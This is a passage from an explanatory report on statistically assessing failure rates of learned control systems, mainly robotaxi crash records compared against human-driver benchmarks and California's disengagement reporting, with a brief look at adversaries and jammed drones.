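# Measuring failure of learned control systems in open environments and under adversaries

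## Failure rates, new conditions and opponents

A learned control system is a machine that acts in the physical world through behaviour wholly or partly learned from data. The best-known civilian example is the robotaxi, a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates with nobody at the wheel. Engineers train much of that software on examples, so they cannot check it line by line against a specification as they might check a lift controller. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a design beforehand, which makes evidence from actual operation more important. (Many driverless cars also carry simpler safety subsystems, able for instance to bring the car to a safe stop, and engineers can verify those by older methods.)

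In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often in the last seconds before impact. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays an account of the Ukrainian response, called target lock, by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Guidance software then tracks the target through the drone's camera, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone flies on towards whatever the operator marked. According to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, recognise the objects and steer the drone over this last stretch. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes such a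 system as a computer that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to match, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

The robotaxi and the drone both operate in environments that nobody could fully describe in advance. The drone also faces opponents who are trying to make it fail, whereas most people the robotaxi encounters do not care whether it fails.

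### Failures and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted. The assessor has to choose both what counts as a failure and how to measure exposure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use "failure" for whichever event the assessor cares about, whether a crash, a death, a near miss or a human-initiated disengagement (a switch from automated to human control during testing). *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives rates for American drivers of about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Counting reported crashes as failures therefore gives a rate about 170 times as high as counting deaths. Many crashes also go unreported, and allowing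 for them roughly doubles the crash rate, to 382 per 100 million miles.

A drone can fail by missing its target or by making an unintended engagement, a use of force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. One specialist UNN interviewed worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. These two kinds of failure need separate counts because a weapon can have a low rate of one and a high rate of the other.

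Exposure for cars usually means miles, and for weapons it means engagements attempted. Even mileage can be uncertain. American operators must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, but the matching mileage may have to come from company announcements. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used published milestones (170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, 200 million in February 2026) to estimate the driverless mileage of the robotaxi company Waymo in four cities. The estimate was roughly 116 million miles for the period that the crash reports covered. For the same number of crashes, raising the mileage estimate from 100 to 130 million lowers the crash frequency from 6.3 to 4.8 per million miles.

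### What a count can support

The standard model treats failures as a Poisson process: every mile carries the same small chance of failure, whatever happened on the miles before it. If a fleet has *x* failures in *n* miles, the best estimate of its failure rate is *x/n*. Luck alone will push the count up or down, so the estimate needs an interval around it. Once *x* is above 30 or so, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs

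from (*x* − 1.96√*x*) / *n* to (*x* + 1.96√*x*) / *n*.

For smaller counts, statisticians use an exact interval based on the chi-squared distribution, as *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does for crashes at individual road junctions.

Suppose one fleet has 100 failures in 50 million miles and another has 4 failures in 2 million. Both have an estimated rate of 2 per million miles, but the interval for the larger fleet runs from 1.6 to 2.4, and the exact interval for the smaller one runs from 0.5 to 5.1. The interval narrows relative to the estimate as the number of failures grows, so a safer system takes longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. If the failures are deaths, and the cars kill people as often as human drivers do, that requires 8.8 billion miles.

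When there are no failures, the formula above gives zero plus or minus zero, but one can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. With a true failure rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. The rule also applies to weapon engagements. If a weapon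 hits in thirty out of thirty attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still nearly 10%.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would have happened at most 5% of the time, as Zhao and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper. It is not the probability that the system's rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a belief held before the test, and the result depends heavily on that belief. Under the paper's cautious version of this reasoning, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million death-free miles, instead of 275 million, to conclude with 95% probability that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

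All of this assumes that the chance of failure per mile is constant. A major software update can change it, as can a different city or season. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) therefore limits its results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. Miles are also not quite independent, since operating data can cluster by route and weather.

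### A failure rate is a weighted average

Nobody approves a robotaxi for every road on earth. Each system has an operating domain: the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its operator or a regulator allows it to work. The operating domain covers what the car may meet, but not how often it will meet it. With those frequencies added, a simple identity links the overall failure rate to the failure rate in each condition:

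overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the failure rate in the first condition and *w*₁ is that condition's share of total exposure. The other conditions use the same notation, and the shares add up to one. This is the law of total probability. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula in the 2025 paper to express a driverless car's chance of failure per traffic scenario, and it assumes nothing about how the car works inside.

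Suppose a hypothetical car meets only two conditions, ordinary driving and road closures. It fails once per million miles in ordinary driving and once per thousand miles at closures. Closures make up 0.1% of its miles at first, but this rises to 10% when the city starts digging up its streets.

| Condition | Failures per million miles in that condition | Share of miles before | Adds to overall rate | Share of miles after | Adds to overall rate |
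|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1 | 99.9% | 0.999 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Road closures | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 10% | 100 |
| All driving | | 100% | about 2 per million | 100% | about 101 per million |

The overall failure rate has risen fiftyfold, although the car's software, sensors and competence at each task have not changed.

In the "before" columns, half of all failures come from the one mile in a thousand that runs through a closure, and a test fleet could easily miss this. A million test miles include only about a thousand miles of closures. At one failure per thousand closure miles, a fleet has an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of driving them all without a failure. The rule of three still applies if *n* counts only closure miles. A thousand of them without a failure support an upper bound of 3 failures per thousand closure miles, however many ordinary miles the fleet also drives.

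### When the conditions change

Machine-learning researchers would call what happened to the invented car distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or measured on and those it now operates in. The term covers several quite different kinds of problem, which the identity helps to distinguish.

In the road-closure case, only the shares changed. This is the mildest kind of change, because anyone who had measured both failure rates separately could have used the new shares to predict the rate of 101 per million before the closure. A single overall rate would not have been enough to make that prediction. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with three imaginary agents, programs trained by trial and reward, whose surroundings drift ever further from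 those they were trained in. One holds steady, one declines slowly, and one begins as the best of the three and ends as the worst. All three have the same average score of 10, so anyone choosing by the average would have no reason to prefer the steady one.

Reweighting fails when the new surroundings include an unmodelled condition, one that the design, the training data and the tests did not cover. The sum then includes a term whose failure rate is unknown, and past mileage elsewhere does not supply it. By the rule of three, if a condition never came up in *n* independent miles, then with 95% confidence it makes up less than about 3/*n* of miles driven in the same circumstances, so it can hardly have affected the overall failure rate so far. But this holds only while conditions keep occurring at the old frequencies. A flood or a new design of roadworks barrier can go from affecting no miles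 to affecting a great many in a week.

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes the system and changes behaviour to make it fail. In the invented car's record, traffic and weather set the share of each condition regardless of how well the car handles it, but an adversary would choose the conditions the car handles worst. An adversary who could put out cones would make the car meet nothing but closures. Its failure rate would then be 1,000 per million, the largest single rate in the sum, and the average of 2 per million would be too low by a factor of 500. If the engineers fixed the car's handling of closures, the adversary would move on to the next-worst condition or invent one that no test had included.

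Opponents do not know every weakness, and jammers and decoys cost money, so the failure rate that matters is the worst one among the conditions they can find and afford to create. Each side also adapts to the other. Jamming is a countermeasure, meaning anything an opponent does to make a weapon fail, and target lock is a response to jamming that lets a drone make its final approach without a radio link. The opponent then has a reason to work on deceiving the camera. Fujimoto and colleagues class deliberately altered images as a type of distribution shift, which fits the definition, but the label can mislead because a shift that responds to the system will not average out over more exposure the way a run of bad weather does.

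### Where the views divide

Some people hold that crash rates over real miles are enough to judge the safety of driverless cars, provided that they are compared with a human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted to the same places, roads and crash definitions). They can cite the studies summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which found lower crash rates for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Others measure progress by disengagements, which are far more common than serious crashes and so yield a usable number much sooner. Sceptics of both measures answer that a road record, however long, cannot certify that the cars are safe in conditions they have not yet met. Advocates of stress testing would deliberately search for conditions in which the system fails, usually in simulation, instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Those who study attacks on learned systems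 hold that the average failure rate is the wrong measure once an opponent picks the conditions. People also disagree about whether autonomous weapons must prove themselves in trials before anyone uses them or whether combat is the only test that counts.

Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether a low failure rate in familiar conditions predicts how a system will behave in unfamiliar ones. The second is how long a measured rate of crashes or hits stays accurate after an enemy has started to study the machine.

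## The view that crash rates over real miles settle the question

Public roads expose a driverless car to situations that nobody thought to include in simulations or track tests, and each occurs at its real frequency. If the car mishandles something its designers forgot, the resulting crash is still recorded. Crashes are also what people want to prevent. Counting injuries measures that harm directly, while using human takeovers or simulator scores requires a further argument connecting them with injuries. Crash and injury counts also cover the whole service, including the learned software, the brakes, the maps and the remote staff who can advise the car.

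Researchers at Waymo have taken this approach furthest. They also point out that the company's cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. They argue that a car that handled these situations badly could hardly keep its crash rate far below that of human drivers.

Waymo does not rely on crash rates alone. Before it releases new software, it prepares a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), and it later uses the road record to check that the argument was sound. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a paper on the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues recommend reading crash rates together with other methods. They use the road record to answer the fairly narrow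 question of whether these cars crash more or less often than the people now driving in the same places.

### Building the human benchmark

Human crash rates are calculated by dividing the police-reported crashes in state databases by official estimates of miles driven. A national rate would be a poor benchmark for a robotaxi because people crash at very different rates in different cities. In the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. These benchmarks therefore cover only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the kinds of road being compared, which leaves out freeways.

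Crash rates also differ between streets within a county. Suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with 4.8, the rate those people would have if they drove where the robotaxis drive. This is the weighted average from the previous section, with human failure rates and Waymo's shares of exposure. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers without this adjustment and much better with it. Crash rates also rise late at night, but Waymo's researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage comes as annual averages.

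The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are. Police records also omit vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo omits crashes in which its own car made no contact.

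Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes. A federal estimate holds that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This is probably the adjustment most open to doubt, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, Waymo's injury-crash rate up to June 2026 would still be about 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%. There is no equivalent estimate for airbag deployments. Waymo leaves the human rates for those and for serious injuries uncorrected, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

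The researchers also have to choose which crashes to count. Minor crashes are plentiful, but a robotaxi company reports scrapes that human drivers wouldn't report. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the federal regulator (excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists), neither party's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Deaths are well recorded but very rare. Waymo's researchers mostly use categories between these extremes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deploys, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. They count injuries to people inside or outside the robotaxi, regardless of who caused the crash.

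### Waymo's record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's crash rates were significantly below the human benchmark for all three kinds of outcome it measured. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the study's eleven crash types.

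Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo reports crash rates, percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which are enough to calculate the crash counts. For example, it reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12%, so human drivers would have had 1,024 and Waymo had 183. The intervals in this table are calculated from such counts using the exact Poisson method.

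| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

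These intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's count. An error in the benchmark would shift a whole row. The bottom row may also change as police reports arrive, because Waymo uses them to classify serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes has been fairly stable. Kusano and colleagues found an 85% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles, when Waymo had only about three injury crashes. The fleet has since driven nearly forty times as far, and the estimate has changed by three percentage points, although the researchers have also refined the benchmark.

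The reductions for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 65% below the human benchmark in Los Angeles (0.86 versus 2.49 crashes per million miles) and 90% below it in San Francisco (0.67 versus 6.71). Most of the difference between those reductions comes from the human benchmarks, because Waymo's own rates differ much less. In Atlanta, the company lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, with roughly a 15% chance of having none.

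Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, so these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. A car can avoid turning across another vehicle's path more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

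### The insurance institute's count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit best known for crash-testing cars, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo's researchers raise the human crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report. The IIHS researchers instead went through the robotaxi reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

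IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers filtered the crash reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, then incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes. They read the account of each one and judged its severity from the impact, the damage and the injuries. For example, they coded a crash as unlikely to reach the police if somebody complained of pain but left the scene, and as reportable if an airbag deployed.

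Only 22% of the 736 passed: 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's, 10 involving Zoox's and 10 involving other companies' cars. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. A person was supervising the car in 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes. The other 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 per million miles, which IIHS put at 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years, implying a human rate of about 4.0. The interval formula from the previous section gives 64 ± 15.7, or 48 to 80 crashes, which is 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles. Compared with a human rate of 4.0, Waymo's cars had between 60% and 76% fewer crashes. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back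 of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often.

The researchers sorted the crashes by hand, and another reader might have counted more of them as reportable. But Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 driverless Waymo crashes. The method probably overstates Waymo's crash rate relative to that of human drivers, because it counts the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, while many drivers don't report even the crashes that the law requires them to.

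The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) lists a further limitation. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The correction least favorable to Waymo would remove all of those crashes from the human total but keep the freeway miles. This lowers the human rate to about 3.1, and Waymo's rate is still 59% below that.

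Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, the last year of the study, and IIHS notes that the sample was small. With so few crashes, the true rate there could be well below or well above the human one. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected from its benchmark. These figures are reassuring, but they come from the company and cover a more serious class of crash.

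The gap between estimates is harder to explain in San Francisco, where IIHS found a 35% reduction and Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and severities, and Kusano and colleagues had already found a smaller reduction for police-reported crashes (55%) than for injuries (85%). Waymo's reweighting towards the streets where its cars do most of their driving may explain some of the remaining gap. Both sources find a reduction, but its size in a dense city depends a good deal on which crashes are counted and which streets are used for comparison.

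### Deaths

Showing that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to show that it is *better*. Let *r*₀ be the human death rate per mile and *r*₁ the lower rate that the cars really have. The required mileage is

*n* = *r*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)]².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles against 1.09, the test needs just over 11 billion miles. For cars that are only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so large improvements take far fewer miles to detect than small ones. This is why Waymo can demonstrate an 80% reduction in injuries with a fleet that covers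 a tiny fraction of the miles people drive.

Kalra and Paddock thought even these figures were optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human fatality rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and better-designed cars account for much of the fall.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports a total of three fatal collisions involving its cars up to late August. In two of them, a human driver or rider ran into the back of an empty Waymo, once in standstill traffic and once as the car slowed to turn into a parking lot. In the other, a human driver reportedly hit a jaywalking pedestrian, and the impact threw the man against the side of an empty Waymo. According to Westword, Waymo's cars were not at fault in any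 of the three.

At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce 2.96 deaths. If all three collisions fell within that distance, Waymo's count is almost exactly what the national average predicts. But three events are weak evidence against the cars. The exact interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to three times it. The two figures also measure different things. Kalra and Paddock's figure is for deaths on every kind of road, while Waymo's is for its own vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. Several vehicles may be involved in one fatal crash, so a human benchmark in Waymo's unit would be higher than one that counts crashes.

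Leaving out the three collisions because other people caused them would bias the comparison, since the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that a blameless driver could not have prevented. With three deaths counted, the upper 95% bound falls below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles only after about 711 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would need up to two more years without another death.

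Waymo accepts that it cannot yet assess deaths separately. It has published benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will use them once its cars have driven enough miles. Until then, the best available evidence is the combined category of serious injuries and deaths, in which Waymo's cars had three crashes against an expected 58. This is strong evidence that they have far fewer such crashes, but it does not show whether the few that remain are unusually likely to be fatal.

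### Whose numbers, and which drivers

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark, adjustments and crash severities for most of this work, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the results, which could bias those choices. Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the human rate behind that figure may have counted some crashes twice. They built a different benchmark from the trips and crashes that Uber had reported to California's utilities regulator for 2020. Driverless Cruise cars had a higher crash rate than Uber's drivers in the same city, and Waymo's had a lower one, but Chen and Shladover considered both samples too small to support a conclusion.

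In Waymo's favour, it publishes its mileage, the identifiers of the federal crash reports and the benchmark data, so others can redo the calculation, and its methods have passed peer review. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent. That study is stronger evidence because its researchers and human benchmark are independent of the companies, though its crash reports and mileage still came from them. At the human rate of 4.0 crashes per million miles, 64 crashes correspond to 16 million miles, so Waymo would have had to overstate its driverless mileage threefold to hide a crash rate no better than that of human drivers. An error of that size seems very unlikely in a figure the company publishes city by city.

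Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined, one at a time, 78 driverless Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four, not counting a few in which the Waymo had stopped somewhere it should not have.

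Critics may also reasonably object that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and ask for more than an improvement on them. Waymo replies that these people are on the road now, so the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change the number of crashes. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to build, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Waymo has been compared with drivers of newer cars, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Even if a careful driver has half as many injury crashes as the average one, which would halve the 3.77 in the table, Waymo's rate is still 64% lower.

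Robotaxis also drive empty between fares, which must lower the injury count somewhat because there is no one inside to injure. Airbag deployments are a useful check because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% below the human benchmark, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

Waymo's crash count excludes crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle, and driving more miles will not correct this. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV swung around the stationary car and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital. Nothing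 touched the Waymo, so the crash does not count. The rule is consistent, because the human benchmark would also omit a crash that a driver caused in this way. But if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do, a comparison of contact crashes will miss some of the harm. Only two of the 78 crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, which suggests that the omission is small at present.

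### Crashes without mileage

All of the American crash counts since 2021 depend on one federal order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes this as a way to learn promptly of crashes that raise safety concerns. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash by handing control to a human at the last moment.

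NHTSA wanted the crash reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, which didn't require mileage. So for most companies, the public has crash counts but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

An amended order that took effect in June 2025 also changed the numerator by raising the damage threshold for reporting, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date are not comparable. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments stayed reportable throughout, which is another reason to prefer them. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about companies that report too few. In 2026, NHTSA asked in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* for approval to continue the collection for three more years.

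IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considers the present reporting system too poor to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues add that reading crash narratives by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS wants a national system that collects both crash and mileage data in a standard form.

Tesla reported two robotaxi injury crashes to NHTSA in July 2025, and Understanding AI found none from August to the middle of March 2026. Tesla redacts the narratives from its reports, and the federal order does not require it to give the mileage, so no one can turn the count into a rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla launched its service, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla's cars would have to cover about 920,000 miles without an injury crash before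 one could say with 95% confidence that they beat that benchmark. If they drove less than that from August to mid-March, the absence of injury crashes is compatible with a fleet no safer than human drivers. The result would also describe the cars together with any safety drivers on board.

The crash rates that Tesla publishes for Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars, do not settle the question, because they describe a person supervising the software, mostly on freeways in the years before late 2022. Tesla also revised the rates in January 2023. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) found that the revision raised the Autopilot crash rate for one quarter of 2019 by 12.7% and lowered the rate for a quarter of 2020 by 10.8%. Goodall also calculated that the revised rates for driving without Autopilot imply that Tesla's customers drove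 6.3 times as far with their active safety features off as with them on in the first quarter of 2020, even though automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. Without the underlying counts and miles, Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had classified the crashes in some unusual way or left some out.

Apollo Go, a robotaxi service in China, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That would be plenty for a comparison of injury rates, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data for those miles.

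## The view that human takeovers measure progress, and why California dropped it

A company that has just begun testing a driverless car has driven too few miles to learn much from its crash rate. But the safety drivers who sit behind the wheel during tests often take over from the software, and the company can count these takeovers, called disengagements. From 2014, California required companies testing on its public roads to report disengagements, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year.

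Disengagements are common enough to give a usable rate quickly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) tested a small self-driving vehicle that delivered mail around the University of California, San Diego. It drove itself for 89.9 kilometres, and its safety driver stepped in once every 380 metres on average. That is about 236 takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within 13%. The vehicle would have reached Kalra and Paddock's 96 events in 37 kilometres, whereas observing that many deaths would take billions of miles.

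Each takeover also happens at a known place and time, so engineers can look for the fault and fix it before anyone gets hurt. Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue against using disengagements to judge safety, but they accept that many disengagements are near misses. Near misses help show how far a car is from its safety target, even if it has never crashed. Zhao and colleagues also cite an analysis by Banerjee and colleagues in which disengagements per mile fell over three years as companies accumulated mileage, which one would expect if the cars were improving.

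### What California counted

The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations of the autonomous mode. For cars with a test driver, it applied when a failure in the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it applied when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required deactivation. Companies had to state the type of road, explain the cause in plain language and say whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. They also had to report each car's monthly autonomous mileage.

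It matters who started a disengagement. If the system hands over control, it has at least detected that something is wrong. If the driver takes over, the car may have been heading for a crash with no sign of a fault, or the driver may just have been nervous. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews earlier research on California's records. Drivers started about half of the disengagements in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, and 25% in a later study of the state's records by Boggs and colleagues. This may not be a real decline, because the samples differ and, before 2018, some companies did not clearly report who had started a disengagement.

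In both cases safety depends on the driver reacting in time. In companies' reports from 2015 to 2017, drivers took control an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds after an alert, faster than the 1.13 seconds an average motorist takes to brake. Some researchers cited by Song and colleagues expected these times to lengthen as test drivers came to trust the cars.

### How the number can change when the car does not

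A company can tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, or to wait until a collision looks likely. The cautious instruction produces more disengagements from the same car. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers also intervene when an unfamiliar traffic pattern makes them doubt the car, or when the ride is uncomfortable. The count also misses dangerous moments that neither the driver nor the car detects and that end without a crash only by luck.

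Engineers also decide how readily the car gives up control, and giving it up too readily can be dangerous. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes an account of the federal investigation, according to which a diagnostic check could register a trivial rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A more tolerant check would probably have prevented both the disengagement and the crash.

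The route also affects how often drivers take over. The mail vehicle in San Diego averaged 414 metres between takeovers in the summer of 2019 and 283 metres in the autumn, with the same safety driver throughout. Paz and colleagues attribute the drop to the traffic and crowds that returning students brought. Their figures imply about 175 takeovers in summer and 61 in autumn, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders could not adjust for routes the way Waymo's researchers adjust the human benchmark.

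Finally, the reports left out the cars that had finished testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the last full reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025, and notes that companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they need in order to charge passengers. According to the California State Assembly, 4.192 million of that year's 9 million test miles were driverless. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, and the miles it drove under its deployment permit never entered the disengagement reports. A company's success could therefore make its published rate worse, because its most reliable cars moved into paid service while its newer software and harder routes stayed in the record.

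### A doubling that hides more danger

Suppose a test fleet drives 100,000 miles every year with the same software on the same routes. Its cars get into 200 situations a year that would worry an attentive driver. In 50 of these the car will crash unless the driver acts, and in the other 150 it will recover by itself. In the first year the drivers take over in all 200, early enough to prevent 49 of the 50 crashes.

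By the second year the drivers trust the car more and wait a little longer before taking over. In 100 of the harmless situations the car recovers before they act, so they take over only 100 times. But they also wait longer in the 50 dangerous situations, and five of those now end in a crash.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the car needs help to avoid a crash | 50 | 50 |
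| Disengagements | 200 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 1,000 |
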